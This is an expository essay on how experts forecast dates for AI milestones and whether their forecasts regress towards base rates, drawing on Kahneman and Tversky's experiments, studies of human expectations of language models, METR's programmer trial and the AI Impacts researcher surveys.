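# How experts predict when AI will reach milestones, and whether they correct for base rates

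## What a milestone forecast is and what it means to correct one

A milestone forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The level may be narrow, such as a score on a named test, or broad, such as doing every human job. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, put a long list of questions to 169 specialists and superforecasters (generalists with an unusually good record, mostly on geopolitical questions). One was what year an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%.

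These forecasters had expected slower progress, but it is harder to identify their mistake, if any, because they could have arrived at 2.3% in very different ways. One superforecaster might have given a low probability because the AI systems of 2022 seemed clumsy at mathematics. Another might have thought the systems were rather good, but lowered the probability after remembering how many promised breakthroughs in AI came late. Advice to look at the track record would have given the first forecaster something new to consider, but the second had already taken it into account. Correcting a forecast therefore requires knowing something about how the forecaster reached it.

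A forecast also has to be checkable, and many old ones are not. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy tried to learn from past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, but learned little. The forecasts were often too vague to judge, the facts needed to check them were hard to find, and few forecasters had stated how confident they were.

Even the Olympiad milestone needs its conditions stated precisely. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in 2025. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that his company's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the human contestants did, with no tools or internet. A small change in the conditions makes a different milestone. For example, the forecasting website Metaculus has a question about an *open-source* AI winning gold, and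 OpenAI's experimental in-house model would not count.

### Two ways to ask for a date

Forecasters can give the probability that a milestone will arrive by a set year, or the year by which its arrival reaches a set probability. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and specialists 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the breadth of human ability) exists. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) uses the second format. At one point, the combined forecast of 284 people gave a 25% chance of a win by February 2025, 50% by April 2026 and 75% by March 2028, and a 0.8% chance of a win after 2099.

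Both formats are about points on the same curve, F(t), which is the probability that the milestone arrives by time t. The fixed-year question is "what is F(2030)?" and the fixed-probability question is "at what t does F(t) reach 0.5?" The curve can only rise or stay level, and it need not reach 1, since a forecaster may think the milestone will never arrive. A consistent forecaster would describe the same curve in either format, but surveys of AI researchers have found that the format shifts the dates considerably.

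A forecaster's median date is the year at which F(t) reaches 0.5. A forecaster with a median of 2035 thinks the milestone is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never. They may think it quite unlikely to arrive in 2035 itself, although the median is easy to misread as a prediction of that year.

A group's median date involves a second median, this time across people. Suppose three forecasters give 2028, 2035 and 2090 as their own fifty-fifty years. The group median is 2035, while the mean is 2051 because the one distant date makes it later. Survey organisers like the median partly for this reason. But three people who all answered 2035 would produce the same group median, so it doesn't show how much the forecasters disagree. It also doesn't show how unsure each person was. Some organisers combine the forecasters' whole curves first and then read off the fifty-fifty year, which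 can give a different date from the same answers.

### Base rates, impressions and regressive forecasts

Much of the vocabulary for judging such forecasts comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), they imagined an editor who has just read the manuscript of a novel and must guess its sales. The editor's knowledge of the author, plot and style is case evidence, which they called singular information. The base rate is how novels have generally sold, and the reference class is the set of novels the editor counts. A base rate comes from observed outcomes, unlike a Bayesian prior, which is whatever a person believed before the latest evidence came in, on any grounds.

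Choosing the class takes judgement. The most natural comparison is with other books by the same author, but the new one may sell more or fewer copies than any of them. Using all hardcover novels gives a reliable average, but those books have little in common. Kahneman and Tversky thought that books on the same topic might be the best compromise.

Suppose the editor likes the manuscript and says that only one in twenty comparable books was more impressive. If asked to predict sales, the editor will probably place the book in the top 5% of sellers. This is impression matching, in which the forecast is exactly as extreme as the impression. Kahneman and Tversky, in *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4*, called the underlying habit representativeness. People order the possible outcomes by how well each one represents their impression of the case, and pay little or no attention to base rates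 or to how accurate such predictions tend to be.

But book sales are hard to predict. Suppose books of this type sell 4,000 copies on average, and the editor, who is enthusiastic about this one, predicts 12,000. If the editor's past impressions had no connection with sales, the best guess for every manuscript would be 4,000. If they had predicted sales perfectly, the best guess for this one would be 12,000. Predictability, written ρ, is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes for a kind of question. For most questions it is between 0 and 1, so the forecast should be between the two figures, and closer to 4,000 the lower ρ is. In the simplest version, the forecaster multiplies the gap between the two figures by ρ and adds the result to the average. A forecast moved towards the average in this way is called a regressive forecast.

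Regression can make a forecast earlier as well as later, so it is not necessarily cautious. If comparable milestones took six years on average and a forecaster's impression is that this one will take thirty, the regressive forecast is less than thirty years.

Some kinds of questions are much more predictable than others. Kahneman and Tversky considered temperature highly predictable and stock prices much less so. Predictability also depends on how far off the event is. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) recounts a finding from *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts, that both specialists and generalists grew less accurate the further off the events were, at a rate that varied with the region, the period and the quantity being forecast. If AI forecasts follow this pattern, a forecast about AI in twenty years should be closer to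 the class average than one about AI in two years. How much closer is unclear, because Tetlock's study had no data bearing directly on whether forecasts beyond three to five years are futile.

Kahneman and Tversky contrasted an internal and an external approach to predicting dates, which later writers call the inside view and the outside view. A builder who takes the inside view checks the job for problems, finds none likely, and promises a date. But the building will be on time only if the materials arrive, the workers do not strike and the weather holds. If there are ten such hazards, each independent and 10% likely, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A builder who takes the outside view instead asks how long similar projects usually take.

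AI milestones may not have an outside view of this sort. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a question with little or no relevant base-rate data, where the expert has only case evidence to go on. "When will AI win gold at the Olympiad?" looks similar. They suggested a partial solution, which is to change the quantity being compared. Development projects in different technologies can be compared by the percentage each went over budget, even though their costs can't sensibly be compared. For AI, we could similarly ask how early or late people's dates for milestones have usually been. That gives us a rough reference class, but it consists of past forecasts and assumes that today's forecasters resemble the earlier ones.

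### Three errors that are easy to confuse

Forecasts for a set of milestones can be too early or too late on average. They can also be spread too widely, so that the earliest forecasts are too early and the latest are too late. Their intervals can be too narrow, so that outcomes fall outside them more often than the forecaster's stated confidence allows. A set of forecasts can have any one of these errors without the other two, as the invented numbers in the table show. The second column gives the actual wait for each of five milestones. Each remaining column gives one forecaster's estimates in years, with the width of their intervals in the heading.

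| Milestone | Actual wait | Late on average (±4) | Too widely spread (±3) | Intervals too narrow (±½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| E | 8 | 11 | 10 | 7 |

The late forecaster is off by three years every time but gets the order and spacing of the milestones right, and every interval contains the true wait. The forecaster who spreads the dates too widely gets the average wait right, at six years, and every interval again contains the outcome. But milestone A, forecast to take two years, took four, and milestone E, forecast to take ten, took eight. The forecaster with narrow intervals has neither a constant error nor too wide a spread. The milestones forecast to take five years took five on average, and those forecast to take seven took seven on average, but only C fell inside its interval.

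Each error needs a different correction: subtracting three years, drawing the dates in towards six, or widening the intervals. Impression matching directly produces only the over-wide spread. Kahneman and Tversky treated that spread separately from narrow intervals, although they traced both to the same neglect of predictability. Narrow intervals are also very common. When people give ranges that they are 98% sure of, the truth should fall outside 2% of the time, but in the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cited, it typically did so more than 25% of the time.

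The Olympiad forecast seems to have put the milestone too late, but a single case is weak evidence of that. Calibration means that events given a certain probability happen about that often, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who keeps saying 2.3% should see the event occur about once in every 43 questions. The tournament's participants also underestimated AI progress on three other tests, which makes bad luck a less plausible explanation. On climate technology, however, they overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Because the errors in the two subjects run in opposite directions, averaging them together could cancel out a good part of the error.

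Forecasting too late a date does not show that a forecaster ignored base rates, either. Someone who faithfully applied the base rate from slow decades of AI research would also have given too late a date for the Olympiad. In project planning, the best-known everyday case of neglected base rates, people err in the opposite direction and promise to finish too soon.

### How to recognise impression matching

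The direction of a miss is weak evidence of impression matching. Three other signs would support it: forecasts follow how impressive the systems look, they do not change when predictability or the base rate changes, and outcomes over many milestones are less extreme than the forecasts.

Forecasts that follow impressions are only weak evidence that forecasters fail to correct their forecasts. A system that looks good at mathematics probably is nearer to Olympiad gold, and a sensible forecaster's dates will move with that impression, but less far. A forecast is uncorrected if it is as extreme as the impression behind it. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a simple check, in which the editor estimates what share of manuscripts would have made a stronger impression and what share will outsell the forecast. If the two shares are about equal, the editor has not regressed the forecast toward the average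 at all. For AI, one could ask a forecaster what share of comparable milestones look closer than this one, and then what share will arrive before the forecast date.

A forecaster's failure to adjust a prediction is more telling, because statistical theory specifies how the prediction should change. *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) states that as expected accuracy falls, predictions should move closer to what the base rate alone would suggest. An investigator can therefore hold the case evidence fixed, then either tell forecasters that predictions of this kind have been poor or give them a different base rate, and see whether their answers shift. However, a forecaster who thinks the investigator has chosen the wrong reference class can reasonably disregard its average. This objection will come up constantly with AI, and investigators should answer it before concluding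 that a forecaster has neglected the base rate.

Forecasts can be too extreme even when they are no more spread out than the outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky describe officers of the Israeli army's selection board who predicted the final grades of over 200 candidates for officer training. Predicted and actual grades had almost the same distribution, apart from too few predictions of failure, so comparing the two spreads would not have revealed a problem. But the officers knew from research that the correlation between their predictions and the results was only about 0.2 to 0.4. With equal spreads and a correlation of 0.3, a candidate predicted to finish two grades above the average would on average finish 0.6 of a grade above it. The predictions should therefore have been much less spread out than the grades. Checking for this error requires looking at how the cases with the most extreme forecasts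 turned out.

Kahneman and Tversky warn that forecasts can also look regressive when the forecasters have made no allowance for uncertainty, because people tend to avoid the ends of any scale, even when they are only converting a score from one scale to another. To account for this, Kahneman and Tversky compared predictions with another judgement affected by the same tendency, such as a rating of how good the evidence looks.

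AI milestone forecasts are also hard to score because many of the milestones have not arrived. For forecasts made in 2022, the only milestones with a known date by late 2026 are those that took less than five years. A milestone forecast for 2040 can be in that group only if it came early. If an analyst scores only the milestones that have arrived, distant forecasts will look too late, whatever method the forecaster used. A fair test has to include the milestones that have not arrived, or use questions that resolve in a fixed year whether or not the milestone has arrived.

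## Controlled experiments on how impressions become predictions

In their 1973 experiments, Kahneman and Tversky varied the base rate, the stated accuracy of predictions or the quality of the evidence, and checked whether people's forecasts changed as they should. Their volunteers predicted students' fields of study, men's professions and college grades. More recent experiments have asked people to judge AI systems, which is closer to forecasting milestones, but they mostly measure what people think a system can do today, not when they expect it to do more.

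### Tom W. and the engineers

In the best known of the 1973 studies, 114 graduate students in psychology read a short description of a man named Tom W. A psychologist had supposedly written it during Tom's last year of high school, based on projective tests, in which a person responds to ambiguous material such as inkblots. In the description, Tom was intelligent but not very creative, liked order and tidy systems, made corny puns and had little sympathy for other people. He was now a graduate student, and the psychology students ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each one.

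For comparison, 69 other people, who never saw the description, estimated what percentage of first-year graduate students were in each field. Another 65 people read the description and ranked the fields by how much Tom resembled the typical student there. The psychology students' likelihood ranking was nearly the same as the resemblance ranking, with a correlation of 0.97. Its correlation with the estimated base rates was negative (−0.65) because the description fitted some of the smaller fields well and the two largest fields worst. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although the people who estimated percentages thought humanities and education had about three times as many students.

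That need not be a mistake. A description can outweigh odds of three to one if it is accurate and fits computer scientists much better than everyone else. But the psychology students had little confidence in this one. Kahneman and Tversky asked them how often someone working from projective tests would pick the right field, and the median answer was 23%, compared with 53% for someone working from what high school seniors say about their own interests. The students had relied almost entirely on evidence they considered poor.

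A follow-up varied the stated quality of the evidence. Subjects read sketches of five ninth-grade boys and ranked the same nine fields for each boy. The experimenters told 55 of the subjects that students like them made correct predictions from such sketches about 55% of the time, and told another 50 that the figure was about 27%. The second group should have ranked the fields closer to the base rates, but it didn't. The average correlation between a subject's ranking and the base rates was 0.13 in the high-accuracy group and 0.16 in the low-accuracy group, a difference easily explained by chance.

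The subjects had taken in the warning, though. Those in the low-accuracy group gave their first choices a 56% chance of being right, on average, compared with 70% in the other group. They lowered their confidence but didn't change their predictions. Similarly, an AI researcher who says "I'm really very unsure about this" may still have given the date that best fits their impression, without adjusting it.

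Rankings are imprecise, since a person could shift a lot of probability towards the big fields without changing the order. The study of engineers and lawyers avoided this problem by asking for probabilities. The cover story was that psychologists had written descriptions of 100 successful professionals. One group of 85 subjects heard that 30 were engineers and 70 were lawyers, and another group of 86 heard that 70 were engineers and 30 were lawyers. Both groups then read the same five descriptions, supposedly picked at random, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. The experimenters promised a bonus for accuracy.

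Bayes' rule says exactly how much the mix should matter. The odds that a man is an engineer equal the odds before reading anything, multiplied by how much better the description fits engineers than lawyers:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Both groups read identical descriptions, so the likelihood ratio is the same for both and cancels when we divide one group's odds by the other's. The result is (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44. If the group given the 30% base rate for engineers gives a man even odds of being one, the group given the 70% base rate should give him odds of 5.44 to 1, or a probability of about 84%. The design is clever because this calculation doesn't require knowing how informative the description is.

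The subjects' mean answers were 50% when engineers made up 30% of the group and 55% when they made up 70%. The gap was too large to be chance, so the subjects had not ignored the mix completely, but it was a small fraction of what the rule requires. When asked about a man with no description, they gave median answers of 30% and 70%, which were correct. Kahneman and Tversky also wrote a deliberately uninformative description of Dick, a 30-year-old who was married with no children, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. These details don't help to tell an engineer from a lawyer, so the correct answers were still 30% and 70%. Both groups said 50%, ignoring the base rate that subjects had used correctly when they had no description.

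### Predicting grades from good and bad evidence

Milestone dates are numbers, so the experiments on numerical predictions are a closer match. In two of these, subjects read counsellors' descriptions of college freshmen. Some subjects judged how impressive each description was, as a percentile of the whole class. Others predicted the percentile of the student's grades at the end of the year. The predictions were more uncertain than the judgements, so they should have stayed closer to the 50th percentile, but the two sets of answers were about equally spread out. In the study with the longer descriptions, the standard deviation was 22.2 percentile points for the judgements and 21.4 for the predictions.

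A master's thesis by Ruth Beyth, which Kahneman and Tversky describe, tested predictions over a longer period. Statistics students read accounts of a single practice lesson given by a trainee teacher, then rated the lesson or predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were as extreme as the ratings, even when the same person made both. This is perhaps the closest of the 1973 evidence to a milestone forecast, because the students used a sample of present performance to predict an outcome several years away.

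The most informative of the numerical experiments gave three groups the same ten percentile scores but described the scores differently. Each group predicted a grade point average from each score. The first group was told that the scores were percentiles of the grade point average itself, so its members only had to convert from one scale to the other. The second was told that the scores came from a test of mental concentration, on which the same person could get quite different results depending on mood and sleep. The third was told that the test measured sense of humour, and that nobody could predict grades from it very accurately.

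Each extra percentile point added 0.030 to the predicted grade average in the group that only converted scales. It should have added much less for the unreliable concentration test. For example, if that test had a correlation of 0.5 with grades, each point should have added about 0.015, but subjects added 0.029. The group given sense-of-humour scores added 0.022, so they made some allowance for the weaker link with grades, but their predictions still implied a correlation of about 0.7 between sense of humour and grades.

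Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people fail to regress their predictions toward the mean when the evidence and the outcome look like signs of the same trait, as concentration and academic ability do but a sense of humour and academic ability don't. If they were right, AI forecasters are most at risk of this error when the evidence looks most relevant. A forecaster may go straight from a system's score on one mathematics test to predicting that it will win a mathematics contest, because the two seem to be the same sort of thing. Someone using that score to predict the automation of every job might at least notice the gap between the evidence and the outcome.

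They also thought that people's confidence depends on how well the pieces of evidence agree. People are more confident that a student will average a B after seeing two Bs than after seeing an A and a C. But scores tend to agree when they measure nearly the same thing, and then the later scores add little information. Similar results on several AI tests that draw on one skill could make people overconfident in the same way.

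### When people do use base rates

Many psychologists objected to the textbook lesson from this work that people ignore base rates. In a 1996 review, Jonathan Koehler argued that people usually give base rates some weight, and that how much depends on the task. They use a base rate more when they have learned it from experience, one case at a time, and when it seems causally connected to the case they are judging. Gerd Gigerenzer suspected that many subjects did not believe the experimenter had drawn the descriptions at random. In the engineer and lawyer study, the descriptions were not in fact random, since everyone saw the same five. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues let people draw descriptions from an urn themselves, their answers came closer to Bayes' rule. He also found that people handle such problems better when the information is given as counts of cases than as percentages.

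These objections weaken the claim that people cannot use base rates, which is somewhat stronger than what Kahneman and Tversky claimed. Their subjects used base rates when they had no description, and Kahneman and Tversky expected very high or very low base rates to have some effect even alongside a vivid description. They also expected base rates to matter more for questions such as whether a student will win a fellowship, where people have no stereotype of a winner and think of a cutoff on a scale of ability. Predicting an AI milestone looks rather similar. But the grade predictions were also on a scale, and they were still too extreme.

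AI forecasters also mostly lack the conditions that Koehler and Gigerenzer identified. Few have personally watched dozens of milestone forecasts succeed or fail. They may have read secondhand statistics showing that earlier predictions of AI went badly, but they use the current systems themselves every day.

Koehler also pointed out that people can disagree about which reference class applies, an objection that is harder to dismiss. In the laboratory, the experimenter says which 100 people the description came from, so there is nothing to dispute. An AI researcher who gives little weight to the failed predictions of the 1960s might be neglecting a base rate, or might have good reasons to think it no longer applies. We can't tell which from the 1973 experiments, because their design removed that disagreement.

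*Coherence and correspondence in the psychological analysis of numerical predictions* (Ganzach, 2009) approaches the dispute by reviewing experiments in which subjects repeatedly see a cue, predict a number and then learn the true number. The best prediction is again regressive, so the experiments can show whether practice brings people closer to it.

In Ganzach's own experiments, some subjects saw the cue in a form that made matching easy, such as a percentile score or a bar graph. Their predictions were at first as extreme as the cue or more so, but moved towards the regressive answer over successive blocks of trials. Subjects in the comparison groups made less extreme predictions and changed little. Ganzach concluded that people match impressions when they have little experience and stop as they learn. This conflicts with Kahneman and Tversky's observation that people do not pick up the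 idea of regression even though it is everywhere in ordinary life.

The subjects who matched impressions had the advantage of making more consistent predictions, which in a task with one cue means a higher correlation with the outcomes. Ganzach points out that someone choosing among job candidates may care only about getting the order right, but someone predicting a share price also needs to get the size right. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher could predict well which milestones will come sooner and still give dates that are much too spread out.

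### What experience does for experts

Expertise does not automatically remove the error. The Israeli officers in the previous section were highly experienced but still made overly extreme predictions. The psychology students who judged Tom W. also had some expertise, at least in projective tests.

Weather forecasters are the standard counterexample. American forecasters have long given probabilities of rain, and studies since the 1970s have found these well calibrated. People who matched their predictions to their impressions could not stay well calibrated for long, because their high probabilities would be too high and their low ones too low. But a weather forecaster answers nearly the same question every day and learns the result the next day, under conditions much like those in Ganzach's experiments.

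A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), observes that experts know a lot about AI systems but necessarily have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence, which makes it difficult for them to become calibrated. They could practise on narrower milestones that arrive sooner. However, the experiments with repeated cues do not show whether skill at those would carry over to a question about all human work, because their subjects practised on the same task they were tested on.

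### Judging an AI from what it gets right

The experiments so far tested how people make predictions about other people. A forecaster judging an AI system must also infer the rest of its abilities from its successes and failures.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how seeing one answer from a language model changes people's predictions about another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used collections of tests, on subjects from law to arithmetic. In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most answers did not lead anyone to revise their estimate, so the researchers favoured pairs that seemed likely to produce a change. They collected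 18,972 judgements.

Participants seemed to have a rough sense of which abilities go together, which is some evidence against the idea that one striking success makes people think better of an AI at everything. Failures had a larger effect than successes. In a statistical model that the researchers fitted to the judgements, the average chance that someone would revise an estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

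People's predictions about language models were often wrong. In one case, people who saw a model solve a problem about household saving became more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong. Vafa and colleagues also used their fitted model, in place of human judges, to estimate people's likely expectations of eight language models and compare them with the models' real answers. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched expectations best if a user relies on a model whenever it seems more likely than not to be right, but worst if the user demands 99% confidence, because people were too ready to trust it after a few good answers. At the 99% level, though, GPT-4 scored only slightly below the best model (0.379 against 0.392 on a scale from zero to one), and no human judges had looked at its answers.

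Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, looked for the rule behind such expectations. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, and measured each problem's difficulty by the percentage of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right, and the average person got 67%. The experiment works because ChatGPT's successes had essentially no relation to human difficulty. It failed about a fifth of the problems, whether they were easy or hard for people.

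The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers were too optimistic about easy problems and too pessimistic about hard ones. They gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. For each ten-percentage-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, the stated chance fell by about three points. Among 222 participants who predicted a randomly chosen person's answers, it fell by six to seven points.

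Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, and they describe it with a formula that should look familiar:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. They derive the formula by supposing that a person has only a vague sense of what is hard for an AI, and so relies on what is hard for people. It has the same form as a regressive forecast, since the person adjusts an uncertain impression towards a reference class. But that class is human beings, which was no help in predicting this system. So people can mispredict AI even when they use a reference class.

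Whether to call this a bias is debatable. A participant who knew little about ChatGPT could reasonably guess that harder problems would be harder for it too, and that may be true of some other system. Dreyfuss and Raux say that projection may come from limited information, and their results come from a 2023 model. The pattern also appears outside mathematics. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose in a series of decision problems, and on average their predictions were much closer to other people's choices than to the model's.

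Projection also affects what people learn from a single result. In another part of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, participants saw ChatGPT pass or fail one problem and then re-estimated its chances of solving another. A success raised their estimates more when the problem was hard for humans. Based on the fitted slope, solving a problem that 87% of people fail raised estimates by about 13 percentage points more than solving one that 7% fail. Failures on easy problems lowered estimates more than failures on hard ones, although that difference was smaller.

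The AI results that make the news are usually successes at things people find very hard, such as Olympiad mathematics. If forecasters reason as these participants did, such a result will raise their opinion of the system's abilities in general and probably lead them to predict earlier dates for milestones. How much earlier those dates should be depends on whether the abilities are correlated in machines, which forecasters can't judge from an impression of human talent.

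Two other experiments in *Human Learning about AI* come closer to changing people's impression of an AI without changing the facts about it. In one, participants repeatedly chose between a person and an AI to solve easy and hard mathematics problems, and saw after each choice whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was better only on the hard problems. For 59 participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and for 58 it was a plain "black box". The underlying success rates were the same in both versions. After 60 rounds, 34% of the chatbot group wanted the AI for everything, compared with 15% of the black-box group.

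The other experiment used real answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Dreyfuss and Raux picked pairs of wrong answers that parents had rated equally useless, but one answer in each pair was a more understandable mistake. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, an answer about where to install the seat doesn't help, but an answer about baby food is strange. Parents who saw the strange kind of mistake lost more confidence in the chatbot, and 39% of them chose to receive a link to it afterwards, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable kind.

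Most participants in these studies were members of the public. AI researchers presumably know more about how odd a system's pattern of failures can be, and weak evidence suggests that knowledge helps. In exploratory analyses, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that whether an AI made its mistakes on easy or hard tasks mainly affected people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Starting expectations matter too. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) who had seen no results expected an AI to do far better than other people at trivia.

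### Forecasting how much AI helps programmers

The research organisation METR ran a trial that compared experts' forecasts with a measured outcome. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use.

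The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, but they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it. After the trial, they still thought AI had cut the time by 20%. Becker's team had also described the study in detail to 34 specialists in economics and 54 in machine learning, and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The economists expected AI to cut the time by 39%, and the machine learning specialists by 38%.

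The experts' error is not evidence that they neglected base rates. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments on set programming tasks, which found that AI made people 56% and 21% faster, an average of 38.5%. An expert who ignored all impressions of the tools and used only these two results as a reference class would have made almost the same forecast. The experts may still have relied on their impressions, since the tools were impressive and everyone expected large savings. The problem with this reference class was that its tasks were simpler and more artificial, whereas these programmers were working on large, mature projects that they already knew very well.

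The programmers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. The correlation between their estimates and the actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. They were wrong mainly about the effect of AI, and moving their estimates toward the average task time would not have corrected that error.

Experience did not correct the programmers either, perhaps because they did each task only once, with or without AI, and never found out how long it would have taken the other way. Weather forecasters, by contrast, find out whether it rained. People can also be poor judges of their own use of AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% of the people given that task did.

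The trial was small, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from it to other programmers or later tools. The 95% interval around the 19% slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. A repeat began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, but both intervals included zero.

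METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. The missing people and tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most, so AI likely saved more time than the study measured. METR thinks AI probably did speed these programmers up by early 2026, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much. If that is right, the forecasts of early 2025, which were wrong for the tools of the time, may have had the right direction for tools that came within a year.

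### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment seems to have randomly shown AI experts a more or less impressive system and then asked them when AI will reach milestones. The closest may be *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), in which people with training or work experience in machine learning rated their agreement with statements about AI before and after a short reading. The readings did not significantly change their ratings, but the study used written arguments rather than demonstrations and measured agreement rather than predicted dates. Surveys of AI researchers have randomly varied the wording of questions about dates, which does not test the effect of seeing a more impressive system.

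Such an experiment would have to separate the effect of the impression from the effect of the information. One way is to show all the experts the same system and its overall test score, and then a few examples of its work. Half of them would see it solve problems that most people can't solve, and the other half would see it solve problems that most people find easy. All of them would know how the experimenter had picked the examples. Since the examples add next to no information beyond the score, the two groups' predicted dates should be about the same, and any gap would measure the effect of the impression.

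An experiment would also need to test whether experts allow for how predictable milestones are, and the systems in this test should really differ. Suppose that milestones in the reference class took six years on average, and that a strong system makes the milestone seem two years away and a weak one makes it seem ten. If the experimenter shows that past forecasts of this kind had a correlation of 0.6 with the outcomes, forecasts regressed toward the average would be 3.6 and 8.4 years. If the correlation was only 0.3, they would be 4.8 and 7.2 years. Experts who match their forecasts to their impressions would answer two and ten in both conditions, perhaps while saying that they felt less sure in the second. Experts who reject the reference class might give the same answers, so the experimenter would have to ask whether they accept it, and why.

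A separate group should rate how impressive each system looks, as a percentile of comparable systems, without predicting anything. Kahneman and Tversky compared ratings with predictions in the same way for the freshmen.

Experts already have strong impressions of current systems, and a few examples would hardly change them. An experimenter might avoid this problem by showing them older systems under false names, though some participants would surely recognise them. The later history of those systems is known, so the experimenter could score the predicted dates immediately. Experts also disagree so widely about dates that a small study could easily miss a real effect, so each participant should predict when several systems would reach several milestones. If the predicted dates then moved less than the impressions did, and even less when the stated correlation was low, that would be good evidence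 that AI experts already correct their forecasts.

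## Surveys of AI researchers and the effect of wording

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers when they expected AI to reach various milestones. News reports usually cite one result, the year by which researchers think machines will probably outdo people at everything. The surveys also include experiments on how researchers arrive at such dates. The organisers randomly assigned researchers to different wordings of nearly the same question. If the groups give very different dates, the wording is almost certainly the cause, since neither group should know more about AI than the other.

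### Who answered and what dates they gave

For its 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences. About 21% of them took part in 2016 and 17% in 2022. In 2023 the organisers added four publication venues, and 2,778 people took part, or 15% of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results of the 2022 and 2023 surveys together.

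The latest survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but its answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, about 10%. They then removed the people they had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580.

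All four surveys covered two broad milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, the organisers told researchers to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The table shows when the researchers' combined forecast reached a 50% chance for each milestone.

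| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved by thirteen years in the fourteen months to October 2023, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by another five in the fourteen months after that.

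We would expect a jump like this if researchers' dates follow their impressions of the latest systems, but also if ChatGPT taught them something. The sizes of the shifts are slightly more informative. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24 and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, both drops of about 35%. If researchers had allowed for how predictable each milestone was, they would probably have shortened the longer wait by a smaller proportion, because more distant events are usually harder to predict. But nobody measured how much their impressions of each milestone had changed, and the similar percentages could be a coincidence.

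Researchers also predicted dates for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment-processing website, and these dates changed much less. For the 32 tasks that were the same in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted date moved one year earlier on average, though it moved later for 11 of them. Most of the tasks were already expected within about a decade, so their dates had less room to move earlier.

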